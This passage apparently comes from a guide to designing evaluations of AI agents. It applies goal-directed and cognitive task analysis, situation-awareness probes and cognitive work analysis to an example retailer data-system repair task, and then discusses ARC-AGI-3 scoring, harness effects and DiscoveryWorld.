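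The evaluator should check whether the order in each plan comes from the work or from the habits of the people who do it. Subgoal 4 has to follow subgoal 3 because nobody can check the figures in a report before it exists. Finding the fault first is sensible when a person has one live system and limited time, but an agent with spare copies of the system can safely do without it. If the grader enforces only the order the work requires, the agent won't be marked down for using an unusual method. This won't help if the subgoals themselves are human habits, which the results for design suggest can happen.

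## Finding out what the agent must know and judge

The tree in the previous section lists the outcomes an agent has to bring about, but not the facts it needs to do so. The evaluator has to identify those facts before building the retailer's system, because an agent can't diagnose a failure that left no trace in the logs, tables or notes.

Goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) can supply a list of these facts. In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley recommends it to designers who need to know what operators must be aware of before designing a system for them. Endsley divides situation awareness (SA) into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for the goal, and projecting what will happen next. An agent at the retailer might perceive that the nightly job stopped at 02:14, comprehend that the stock report is also out of date because it uses the same table,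 and project that tonight's job will stop at the same place.

### From goals to information requirements

The analyst starts with the goals, which Dominguez and colleagues define as items that take cognitive effort and are essential to the task. Finding out why a job stopped would count as a goal, but restarting it would not. The analyst then writes down the decisions that each goal depends on, usually as questions, and lists what someone would have to know to answer each one, but not how they would get that information.

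*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) gives a complete example. One of a controller's goals is to keep aircraft apart, which includes assessing their separation. One question the controller has to answer is whether the vertical separation meets the limits. To do so, the controller has to perceive each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb, comprehend how far apart the aircraft are now, and project how far apart they will be further along their routes. The paper also counts the accuracy of the altitude reading as something to comprehend, so a controller needs to know how good the information is.

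Endsley and Rodgers began with an existing list of air traffic controllers' tasks, then interviewed eight controllers who were working as instructors, twice each for an hour and a half. They also compared the results with seven videotaped simulations, because experts tend to over-generalise when they describe their work. Finally, they sent a full draft to all eight controllers for correction.

Endsley and Rodgers included facts that controllers would like to have but can't get from their present equipment. An evaluator should also include facts that the staff never have, because they test whether an agent admits that it doesn't know something. Endsley and Rodgers left out static knowledge such as rules and procedures, but an evaluator should include it, because an agent new to the retailer lacks the knowledge that a trained controller brings to the job. The agent has to learn that refunds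 reach the central system a day late, just as it has to learn about last night's error message.

The table applies GDTA to two of the retailer's goals, finding the fault (2) and checking the figures against the source (4). The entries are illustrative, and a real analyst would get them from the staff.

| Subgoal and decision | Perceive | Comprehend | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Which stage went wrong first? | When each stage started and stopped; when each table last changed | Which stages failed by themselves and which only lacked input | Whether a stage that is still running will overwrite a repair |
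| 2.2 What made that stage fail? | The error message; recent changes to code, passwords and source files | Which change explains both the error and its timing | Whether the same cause will stop tonight's job |
| 2.3 Which other nights and reports did it affect? | When the fault began; which reports use the same stage | Which past reports are wrong | Which stock orders will rely on the wrong figures |
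| 4.1 Which sales figures could the fault not have changed? | Where each table gets its data; when the fault began | Which sources are independent of the failed stage | Whether late refunds will still change those sources |
| 4.2 Where do the report and the source disagree? | Totals by store and date in both | Whether both define a sale in the same way | How large the difference should be after the refunds arrive |
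| 4.3 What explains each difference? | Refunds, late tills, closed stores | How much of the difference each one accounts for | Whether the rest will disappear by tomorrow |

The time the fault began appears in two rows and helps with a third, since it also narrows down the cause. Endsley and Rodgers found considerable overlap of this kind among the controllers' subgoals. If an evaluator removes the start time from the system, agents may do worse on 2.2, 2.3 and 4.1 together, and this will look like three separate weaknesses unless the evaluator has recorded that all three use the start time.

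Facts the agent must perceive are the easiest to put into a test, because the evaluator only has to write them into a log or a table. The other two columns are easy to neglect. Endsley and Rodgers cite an earlier study of controllers' errors in which 14% involved misidentifying information on the radar display and 47% involved using it inappropriately, with some errors in both groups. Agents may well fail in different proportions, but a task that an agent can pass by finding one line in a log won't show whether it understands what the line implies.

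### Drawing out what experts leave unsaid

If the analyst asks how to recognise a bad sales figure, the database administrator may say only that it looks wrong. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) includes several interview techniques for drawing out more specific answers.

Gary Klein and two colleagues published the critical decision method in 1989. The interviewer asks about a single difficult incident instead of the job in general, because experts often remember unusual cases in detail. Dominguez and colleagues describe four passes through the incident, which together take at least an hour and a half. Suppose the administrator remembers a morning when the report arrived on time but its total was slightly low.

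1. The administrator tells the story briefly from beginning to end.
2. The two of them go through it again and build a timeline of the points where the administrator's understanding changed or a decision was made. One such point is the moment when the administrator stopped trusting the report.
3. The interviewer goes back to each point and asks what the administrator noticed, which sources they consulted and what they were trying to achieve. It may emerge that the row count was lower than on any other Saturday that year.
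4. The interviewer asks how events might have gone under other conditions, for example if the till records had been missing too.

The third pass supplies entries for the table above, such as the usual row count for that day of the week. Each "what if" from the fourth pass is a draft of another version of the test. The account comes from memory, and people can remember events as more orderly than they were, so the analyst should check the timeline against the logs from that morning if the retailer has kept them.

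In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) set out a shorter approach, made up of three interviews, for people who design training courses in the US Navy and in business. Militello (2026) explains that they meant it for practitioners who hadn't studied cognitive psychology, which probably describes most people who write agent benchmarks.

In the task diagram interview, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and marks the ones that need judgement or problem-solving. At the retailer, the expert might mark finding the cause and checking the figures, but not sending the report to finance.

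In the knowledge audit, the interviewer then examines the marked steps by asking how experts differ from novices. The interviewer asks for a time when the expert noticed that something expected hadn't happened, or when the standard procedure wouldn't have worked. The interviewer can also ask when the equipment would have misled someone without experience. The administrator might recall a monitoring page that shows a green tick whenever the job finishes, even if it has processed an empty file. For each example, the interviewer asks why novices find the situation hard and which cues and strategies the expert uses. The green tick then becomes a realistic trap for an agent, and the size of the input file is the cue that a careful agent should look for. The interviewer can also ask what the expert would put into a scenario to teach somebody humility, and the answer is often close to a finished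 test item.

In the simulation interview, the analyst presents a scenario in segments and asks the expert to name the main events and decisions. For each one, the expert explains what they think is going on, which information led them to that view, what else could be going on, what they would do, and what mistakes a beginner would make. Because every expert gets the same scenario, the analyst can compare their answers.

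The experts may disagree. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, 64 interview transcripts showed that anaesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same case differently. If the retailer's two administrators disagree about whether a 0.5% difference needs explaining, the evaluator shouldn't quietly adopt one view as the correct answer. It would be better to ask finance, or to make the difference in the test large enough that both administrators would investigate it.

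The time ranges that Dominguez and colleagues give for the three interviews add up to between two and a half and five hours per expert. Militello and colleagues report that graduate students could consistently use the techniques to obtain experience-based information and write accurate training materials from it. This is encouraging for evaluators who are new to interviewing, although the people who developed the techniques also evaluated them.

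### How much experts leave out

Surgery provides some of the clearest measurements of what experts omit, because researchers can count the steps in a procedure. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers videotaped three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They also interviewed three other surgeons as part of a CTA, which produced a list of 46 steps, and compared the lessons with that list.

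| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share the experts omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts described how to carry out an action for only 13% of the action steps. They were better at naming actions than at conveying the knowledge and decisions behind them. An expert who writes a benchmark task from memory could likewise describe in detail what to produce but explain little about how to judge whether it is right.

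The same three experts recalled more in a CTA interview, describing 44% of the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% with prompting. If each expert leaves out a third of the steps and the omissions are independent, three interviews together will miss about one step in 27. An evaluator who interviews three administrators should expect to miss more than that, because experts probably tend to leave out the same steps, the ones that have become automatic. It may help to interview a recent recruit who still has to think about each step.

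The exact percentages come from only three experts and one procedure, so they could easily be different elsewhere, but a study of ten trauma surgeons points the same way. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compares three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery. The descriptions from CTA were about 70% more complete and accurate than those the surgeons gave unaided, and also than those they gave during a simulation. So an evaluator can't replace the questions with an administrator's running commentary during a repair.

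Research on training provides a partial check on whether the extra material CTA uncovers is important, because trainees taught with it should do better if it is. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) combined randomised trials that compared such training with conventional teaching. Surgical trainees taught with CTA scored on average 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 higher on technical performance. By the usual convention, a difference over 0.8 is large. In pooled results from a wider range of fields, the average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, though it varied a good deal with the CTA method and the training context.

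The surgical evidence is thinner than those numbers suggest. Each of the two estimates comes from four trials, and the review's 12 studies had 327 participants in total. Two studies of medical students found no technical benefit, perhaps because the students knew too little about surgery to use what they were taught. A more basic problem, which Feldon and Stowe identify in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, is that the courses built on CTA in earlier studies differed from the others in lesson design as well as in the source of their content. Better lesson design could therefore explain some of the gain.

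Even clear evidence that CTA improves training would not prove that it produces better tests. Some test designers already use it to assess people. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends building assessments of surgeons from CTA interviews, typically with more than 15 experts over three to six months. Interviewers go through the procedure step by step and collect examples of good and bad performance, errors, and the skills each step requires. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* starts with CTA to find material for scenarios that stop before their outcome, so that participants have to judge what comes next. These papers are precedents for using CTA to design tests, but they are not evidence that it would improve an evaluation of agents.

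### Four conditions for each piece of information

Once the evaluator has a list of information requirements, they decide how the environment will handle each one. They can provide the information with the request, leave the agent to find it, include another source that contradicts it, or make it unavailable. The next table shows these conditions for the delay in refunds, which the agent needs to know about to explain why the report and the till records differ.

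| Condition | What the evaluator puts into the system | What a competent agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | The request mentions that refunds arrive a day late | Uses this to explain the difference |
| Must be found | The refund table records when each refund was made and when it arrived | Examines the refunds after noticing the difference, and works out the delay |
| Contradicted | A staff note gives a delay of one day, but the recorded times show two | Notices the conflict, goes by the recorded times and reports that the note is out of date |
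| Absent | There is no note, and the refund table has no times | Asks finance, or reports the difference as unexplained |

The supplied version serves as a control. Suppose an agent explains the difference in 90% of trials when it is told about the delay and in 55% when it has to find out. About 35 points of its failure rate in the second case come from not finding the information or not recognising its importance. If the agent fails most trials even when told, something else is causing the failures, and the evaluator would learn very little from hiding the fact.

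A contradiction needs more preparation because the evaluator has to decide what makes one source better than the other. In the example, the recorded times are direct evidence and the note is somebody's summary. If two notes disagreed and nothing else in the system helped settle the question, a competent agent could not choose between them and should respond as it would if the information were absent. A grader that accepted only one of the two answers would then reward guessing.

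To create the absent condition, the evaluator has to remove every trace of the fact, including copies in backups, old emails and comments in the code. Agents can search a large system quickly and may find a trace the evaluator missed. The evaluator also has to decide whether anyone is available to answer questions. If nobody is, the agent should finish whatever it safely can and state what it doesn't know.

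Asking at the right time can decide whether a task succeeds. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents at five levels of human involvement, from none to continuous control. In one example, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest flights a day later. An agent working alone kept the customer in business class and failed. An agent working with the human as an equal partner asked about the cabin, booked economy and passed. An agent under still more human control also passed but took 50% more turns.

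Across the benchmark, agents working with a human partner completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. That figure is a maximum, and it doesn't isolate the benefit of asking questions because the partner could also correct the agent's work and approve its actions. The airline example doesn't show that an agent misjudged when to ask, because its settings included an instruction never to ask. To test that judgment, the evaluator has to let the agent choose when to ask.

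An agent could also do well in the absent condition by asking about everything. The evaluator can detect this by comparing how often the agent asks in the absent and supplied conditions. An agent that asks about refunds in 90% of trials when the information is absent and in 80% when it is in the request barely distinguishes between the two. An agent that asks in 70% of trials when the information is absent and 5% when it is supplied misses more of the real gaps, but its questions are much better evidence that it knows what it lacks.

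The evaluator doesn't need all four conditions for every requirement, and the section on coverage explains how to choose among them. The interviews can help rule some out. For example, if the administrators have never seen two sources disagree about which stores were open, a test case with that contradiction would mostly test whether the agent suspects that the task is an artificial puzzle.

### Pausing the task to ask what the agent knows

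An agent can pass a task without having the information on the list. For example, it might never notice the delay in refunds but still pass because there were no refunds that day. Researchers who study human operators check for such gaps more directly with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause a simulation, blank the screens, and ask the operator questions about the situation at all three of Endsley's levels.

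*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) shows how the questions can come from a GDTA. Its 31 participants used a tablet to help a swarm of 20 simulated robots find a target while avoiding hazards that the robots couldn't detect. The researchers listed the job's goals, decisions and information requirements, then wrote SAGAT questions to cover the requirements. An evaluator could similarly turn each cell of the retailer's table into a question, such as "Which past reports are wrong?"

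The study offers some evidence that SAGAT is valid, meaning that it measures awareness. Participants' scores correlated with how close they got the robots to the target and with their own ratings of their awareness. But their performance improved over repeated attempts while their awareness stayed stable, so the two are not the same. Wattearachchi and colleagues also mention pilots whose SAGAT scores rose in a new fighter aircraft although their missions went no better, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics. Since good awareness doesn't guarantee good performance, a correlation with performance is only indirect evidence that the questions measure awareness.

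Because the screens are blank during the pause, operators have to answer from memory, so someone who sensibly looks up a figure whenever they need it may do badly. The questions can also change what operators do next. An operator who hears "Is any robot trapped?" is likely to check for trapped robots as soon as the simulation resumes.

Software offers a way around the second problem. If the evaluator saves the agent's conversation and the state of the environment, a copy can answer the questions while the original carries on without ever receiving them. At the retailer, the procedure could be as follows:

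1. Choose the pauses in advance from the tree, for example just after the agent repairs the job and before it hands over the report.
2. Save the full conversation, any notes the agent has made, and the data system.
3. Start several copies, turn off their tools and ask each one a question. Without tools, a copy can't look up an answer that the original agent didn't have.
4. Discard these copies and let the original continue.

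Answers vary between copies just as results vary between trials, so finding that 14 of 20 copies correctly identify which reports are wrong is more informative than a single correct answer. The method also works only if the evaluator can save the whole environment. If the agent has emailed a real supplier, for example, no copy will include the supplier's reaction.

Questioning a copy leaves the original agent unaffected, but the question can still prompt the copy to draw a new conclusion. A language model still has the earlier logs and query results in its conversation. If the evaluator asks whether the summary table depends on the failed job, a copy may work this out for the first time from a query that the agent ran an hour earlier and never thought about again. A correct answer therefore shows only that the agent had enough information to draw the conclusion. A wrong answer tells the evaluator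 more, because an agent that can't reach the conclusion even when prompted is unlikely to have reached it alone. It helps to begin with the open question from the simulation interview, "What do you think is going on here?", and to put specific questions only to other copies.

Wording can affect the answers too. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on awareness in AI systems, warns that current tests are often sensitive to the prompt and that test material may have leaked into the models' training data. An evaluator can put each question to separate copies of the agent in different wordings, and can invent the retailer's stores, dates and faults so that no model could have memorised them.

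*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) distinguishes awareness as a system's state at one moment from awareness as a lasting capacity to take in information and use it for a goal. Pausing an agent once to question it measures only the state. The retailer's claim is about a capacity, namely what an agent can do in a system it has never seen, so the evaluator should question agents at several points and in several versions of the system.

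### Comparing answers with actions

People can know something important and fail to act on it. Endsley and Rodgers describe a near collision between two airliners in which the controller knew about the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks, and didn't monitor the situation or warn the controller who took over. One of the pilots swerved in time, and 24 people were injured. The first controller might have answered every question correctly on a questionnaire just before the incident.

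An agent's answers may be an equally poor guide to what it does. The evaluator can test this by changing the information and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes too. The two versions of the summary table from the previous section, one complete and one missing 2% of its rows, would work for this. The evaluator saves a run before the agent first reads the table, lets twenty copies continue with each version without asking them anything, and counts how many accept the report's total. The evaluator then runs other copies to the same point and asks them whether the total is right.

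| | Actions differ between the versions | Actions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ between the versions | The agent notices the missing rows and acts on them | The agent can recognise the error when asked, but doesn't use this in its work |
| Answers stay the same | The agent responds to the missing rows but doesn't report them | The agent has probably not noticed them |

Suppose 18 of the 20 unquestioned copies accept the total when the table is complete, and 17 accept it when rows are missing and the total is wrong. That difference could easily be due to chance. If 15 of 20 questioned copies identify the total as wrong in the second version, the agent belongs in the upper right cell. An evaluator who relied on the questions would wrongly conclude that the agent could be trusted to check the figures.

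The change must be one that should affect the agent's decision. An agent that checks the till records first and never opens the summary table will correctly behave the same way in both versions, so the evaluator should read some transcripts before putting an agent in the lower right cell. If the claim is about what the agent will do, its actions should determine the score, and its answers can help explain why it failed.

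## Describing an unfamiliar environment

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) and expert interviews both depend on someone who already knows how to do the work. For the retailer's existing system, that person can be the database administrator. But an evaluator who wants a system that no agent has seen may have to invent one, such as a system in which a retailer's stores pass a single sales file from shop to shop and each store adds its own figures. Nobody has repaired that system, so there is no expert to interview and no usual procedure to record.

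Vicente expected cognitive work analysis (CWA) to fill this kind of gap because it lets whoever does the work decide how to do it. Similarly, a driver whose usual road is closed can get home with a street map but not with a list of turns.

An analyst studying a real workplace has to discover these constraints from documents, engineers and staff. An evaluator who invents a system can write the constraints first and then build the system to match. The description will then be accurate, but the system may not be realistic, so it helps to ask people who run real data systems whether they find it believable.

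### The five phases

Each phase of CWA deals with a different kind of constraint.

1. Work domain analysis describes the system itself: its purposes, its functions and its physical parts. It applies whoever is working and whatever they are trying to do.
2. Control task analysis describes what has to be achieved in particular situations. At three in the morning nobody is waiting for the sales report, but at ten to eight the warehouse manager needs figures.
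3. Strategies analysis collects the different ways of achieving it. To rebuild the missing totals, an agent could rerun the job, add up the till records or ask the stores. The evaluator can try each strategy on the grader to make sure it accepts them all.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers who does what. If only the administrator may alter live tables, the agent has to ask, and the evaluator has to provide a simulated administrator who answers.
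5. Worker competencies analysis covers what the worker must be able to do. It uses Rasmussen's distinction between acting from practised skill, following a known rule, and reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. A test in an unfamiliar environment is mainly meant to require the reasoning.

*Two Methods for Control Task Analysis* notes that analysts get little guidance on how to do control task analysis, and describes two ways of doing it. Two evaluators could therefore easily produce different results. If time is short, work domain analysis should come first, because one description of the system can support many tasks.

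### The abstraction hierarchy

A work domain analysis usually produces an abstraction hierarchy, which Rasmussen set out in 1985. The hierarchy describes one system at five levels. For any entry, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means of achieving it.

| Level | What it contains | The retailer's data system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Give finance and the warehouse a true account of each day's sales in time to use it |
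| Abstract function | Laws, values and priorities that any solution must respect | Every sale counts once; accuracy competes with speed; other data stay intact and payment details stay private |
| Generalised function | The processes that serve the purpose | Collect sales, match refunds to them, add them up by store and date, deliver the report |
| Physical function | What each component can do | The scheduler starts jobs at set times; the database stores and adds up rows; the transfer program copies files |
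| Physical form | Names, locations, formats and appearance | The table "sales_daily"; the folder that holds the logs; dates with the day first |

The abstract functions are probably the most useful level for a test. In a chemical plant they include laws such as the conservation of mass. The retailer's accounts impose something similar:

$$\text{report total} = \text{sales at the tills} - \text{refunds received}$$

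Suppose the tills recorded £240,000 in sales and the central system has received £10,000 in refunds. The report should show £230,000. If it shows £225,400, £4,600 is missing somewhere between the tills and the report, and the agent can find where by comparing the totals after each process. The equation holds however the retailer arranges its tables, so an agent can use it in a system it has never seen, on a fault that nobody listed, and the evaluator can use it in the grader.

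Protecting other data was not one of the five subgoals in the retailer's HTA tree. It appears here, with the other rules that every solution has to follow.

An HTA tree assigns each operation to one goal, whereas an abstraction hierarchy can link a component to several functions and a function to several components. For example, the database both stores the sales and adds them up, and an agent can start the job by hand if the scheduler breaks. After mapping these links, the evaluator can decide which alternatives to leave open and which to block. The map doesn't show which alternative an agent will try or where the agent is likely to go wrong, so the evaluator still needs pilot trials.

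### The DURESS experiments

Vicente and Rasmussen proposed that operators would cope better with unforeseen events if their displays showed a system's functions as well as its parts. They named this approach ecological interface design. Researchers tested it with DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), in which two streams of water feed two reservoirs. In the later version of the simulation, the operator uses eight valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting an outside demand for water.

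The researchers compared two displays. The physical display is a diagram of the components and their settings. The functional display adds information such as the balance between water flowing in and out, shown as a line that is vertical when the two flows are equal.

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) tested the displays on novices and on people with expert knowledge of the theory. Participants watched normal, faulty and random system behaviour, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the system's state. Overall, the results favoured the functional display. Vicente attributed this to the display's closer match to an expert's mental model. *The effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted information in process control tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2000) likewise found that functional information improved performance in three experiments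 on a simulated cooling system for a nuclear power plant.

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente point out in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change* that people who handle unfamiliar faults better with one display might do better with it on everything, familiar or not. To show that a display helps people adapt, researchers have to show that performance falls less with it when conditions change. Faults also test people unevenly in a simulation they control, because a broken valve does not affect somebody who isn't using it.

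They therefore changed conditions in the same way for everyone. Sixteen engineering students each spent about 25 hours on the simulation. After 60 trials, nearly all under normal conditions, they did 20 more in which the speed of all the components varied from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower. Compared with matched earlier trials, completion times rose by 24% for students with the functional display and by 43% for those with the physical one. Slower components would delay anyone, so the evidence that the functional group adapted better is the gap between the two groups. Two of the eight students with the physical display also adapted well, because they had worked out simple rules linking the heater settings to the demand for water.

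In a second experiment, 16 other students all used the functional display. This time the process behaved normally throughout, but in the last 20 trials the researchers unpredictably changed the scales on the screen. Completion times rose by 33% when they distorted the graphics for the functions and by 14% when they distorted the readings for individual components. The students had evidently been relying more on the functions than on the individual components.

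These results suggest that knowing the functional structure helps people adapt, at least to fairly mild changes like these, where components changed speed but every valve and heater kept the same function and purpose. The functional display also worked partly because people could see at a glance whether a line was vertical, an advantage that an agent reading text may not have. An evaluator can test whether knowing the structure helps agents by giving some a list of the retailer's tables and jobs and others the completed hierarchy. If the hierarchy reduces the drop in performance when the system changes, working out the structure was part of the agents' difficulty.

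### Using both methods on one system

*Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues, 2010) compares HTA and CWA analyses of software for planning military helicopter missions. The two methods produced entirely different descriptions. The researchers judged these highly complementary and recommend using both methods on the same system. Their conclusion is the judgement of experienced analysts about one piece of software, and it doesn't show how much using both methods improves a design or a test.

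For the retailer, though, the two methods have fairly distinct uses. HTA shows what an agent has to achieve and where it may fail, and CWA shows what the evaluator can change without making the job impossible. For an invented system, the evaluator can start with CWA, build the system, and ask a few competent people to repair it. The evaluator can then interview them for an HTA, because they have learned how to do the task.

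### Changing the surface and the structure separately

The evaluator can use the hierarchy to control what is new in the environment. A surface change affects only the physical form, while a structural change affects what the components do, how they connect, or the rules that constrain them. The evaluator can make either change without the other, much as Hajdukiewicz and Vicente changed the process in one experiment and the display in the other.

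Suppose that a rerun of the nightly job in the retailer's original system replaces the day's sales. The evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Let the agent repair several other faults in the original system and keep its notes, so that at least some of its experience is known. Save its state.
2. Make a renamed version, in which every table, job and folder has a new name but works as before. A script that repairs the original should also repair this version once somebody has translated the names.
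3. Make a rebuilt version, which keeps the old names but adds the day's sales again at each rerun. The script should now fail. If it still works, the new rule makes no difference to the task.
4. Make a version that is both renamed and rebuilt.
5. Start copies of the agent from the saved state in all four versions, with the same fault and the same grader.
6. Tell some copies in the rebuilt version about the new rule. If they pass about as often as copies in the original, the rebuilt version isn't simply harder to repair.

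The next table gives illustrative results for 100 trials of each version.

| Version | Names and formats | Effect of a rerun | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Replaces the day's sales | 80% |
| Renamed | New | Replaces the day's sales | 77% |
| Rebuilt | Old | Adds the day's sales again | 45% |
| Renamed and rebuilt | New | Adds the day's sales again | 62% |

Renaming alone lowers the score by 3 points, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 11 points. The new rule lowers the score by 35 points with the old names but only 15 with new ones. Much of the drop in the rebuilt version therefore probably comes from the agent relying on a familiar name. It is more likely to check what a rerun does when the job is unfamiliar. An evaluator who ran only the original and rebuilt versions would have attributed the whole 35-point drop to a failure to learn the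 new rule.

The comparison can also change which agent looks better. A second agent might pass 60% of trials in the original system and 50% in the rebuilt one. It would be worse than the first agent at the familiar job but lose only 10 percentage points when the rule changes. However, one new rule is a narrow basis for a general claim about adapting, and running more trials with the same rule won't broaden it. The evaluator needs to test several structural changes, preferably at different levels of the hierarchy.

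### When the training data are unknown

The practice phase controls what the agent has just done but not what was in the model's training data, so evaluators can draw only limited conclusions from each difference.

A large drop after renaming is good evidence that the agent relied on the old names. A small drop shows that it didn't need those names, but it may still have recognised a common kind of nightly job. Similarly, an agent that copes well with the rebuilt version may have worked out the rule from the logs, or it may have seen many jobs in training that double their data when rerun, which is a well-known fault in data systems. Its score would be the same either way, although it would have learned something new only if it worked out the rule from the logs.

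Before the agent explores the changed system, the evaluator can look for signs of prior knowledge by asking copies of the agent, without tools, to predict what will happen if the job runs twice. If most copies predict the new rule, the rule isn't new to them in any useful sense. If they predict the old rule, they may still have seen the new one in training and think it less likely here.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which produces puzzle benchmarks, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier benchmark. The puzzles represented colours as numbers, and the prompt didn't explain which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning used the correct colours anyway, which strongly suggests that its training data included such puzzles. The paper also explains how a developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without copying any test item,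 by generating millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful reasoning. The items in a private test would then be new to the model, but of a kind it had been trained on.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few possible actions but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to discover both by playing. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also published only 25 of the games, and made the 110 private ones harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

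ARC-AGI-3 checked the novelty of its games with a test based on program length. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. For example, if the separate programs have 200 and 300 lines, a joint program of 250 lines or fewer would suggest that the games are too similar. The retailer's original and renamed systems would fail this test, because one script and a list of names would repair both. The rebuilt version would probably fail too, since only one rule differs. Games in ARC-AGI-3 therefore have to differ from each other much more than these systems do, which makes it harder to tell which change caused an agent to fail.

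The designers also ran programs that explored each game's possible states to find levels a player could pass by luck. Outside the introductory levels, random play was supposed to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Then they tested candidate games on more than 450 members of the public. A game qualified if at least two of about ten people completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because they met this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 players completed one game, while all ten players of another completed it.

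An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For a level that the agent completes in $a$ actions and the median successful person completes in $h$, the score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

when the agent is slower than the person. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus that can offset a weaker level, but no game can score above 100%.

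In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that this measure guarantees high human scores, punishes agents that fall short and hides superhuman performance. The complaint about human scores is partly right, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. The cap also hides how far an agent exceeds human efficiency. But momom2 goes too far in calling the measure close to binary, since an agent that needs 25% more actions than the baseline still scores 64%.

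Frontier models scored at most 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the 55 private games the foundation uses to test commercial models and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

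The highest scores depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to save. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

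OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different claims. People remember why they made their last move, so the adapter more closely matches the conditions of the human tests. The standard harness also tests how well a model takes notes.

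### What a constraint analysis would add

ARC-AGI-3's designers didn't use CWA, but they still made games that people can learn without instructions, prevented most lucky wins and kept most of the games private. They also excluded language and specialist knowledge, which removed many of the cues that an agent could recognise from training. The retailer's system can't remove as many of these cues, because a realistic database is full of familiar names and conventions.

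An abstraction hierarchy for each game would mainly help to explain failures. The designers could make one version of a game with new colours and shapes but the same mechanics, and another with the same appearance but one changed mechanic. For models that now score close to 100%, they would first need harder games, because there would otherwise be almost no failures to explain. Outside researchers could make such versions only from the public games, which are also the games that developers are most likely to have used in training.

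The hierarchy would also show that nearly every game has the same purpose at the top, which is to win. The games leave out competing demands like the retailer's, where one person needs approximate results by eight o'clock and another insists on exact ones, and no colleague has to approve a move. A high score is strong evidence that an agent can discover unfamiliar rules efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it can balance such demands. Counting actions would also be a poor way to score an agent working for the retailer, because it would penalise the agent for rechecking the figures.

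DiscoveryWorld, a benchmark from 2024, came closer to real work in some respects. It put agents in a simulated world where they had to form hypotheses, run experiments and act on the results, in subjects such as rocket science and archaeological dating. Its 120 tasks covered eight topics at three levels of difficulty, with several variants of each. It scored whether agents completed the task, took relevant actions and discovered the explanation, so it could distinguish an agent that understood the problem from one that reached the answer by chance.

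Its variants changed the parameters of a task. A hierarchy would help an evaluator sort such changes by their effect. If a different substance causes the same reaction, an agent can repeat the same experiment to find the new answer. But if the reaction now also depends on temperature, the old experiment may give a misleading result, and the agent has to find out why.

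## Choosing tasks that cover the work

An evaluator who has analysed the retailer's system could write thousands of tasks for it, but will probably have time for only a few dozen. Survey researchers have a similar problem and start from a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone they could interview. The evaluator can similarly list the situations a task could test and choose from that list.

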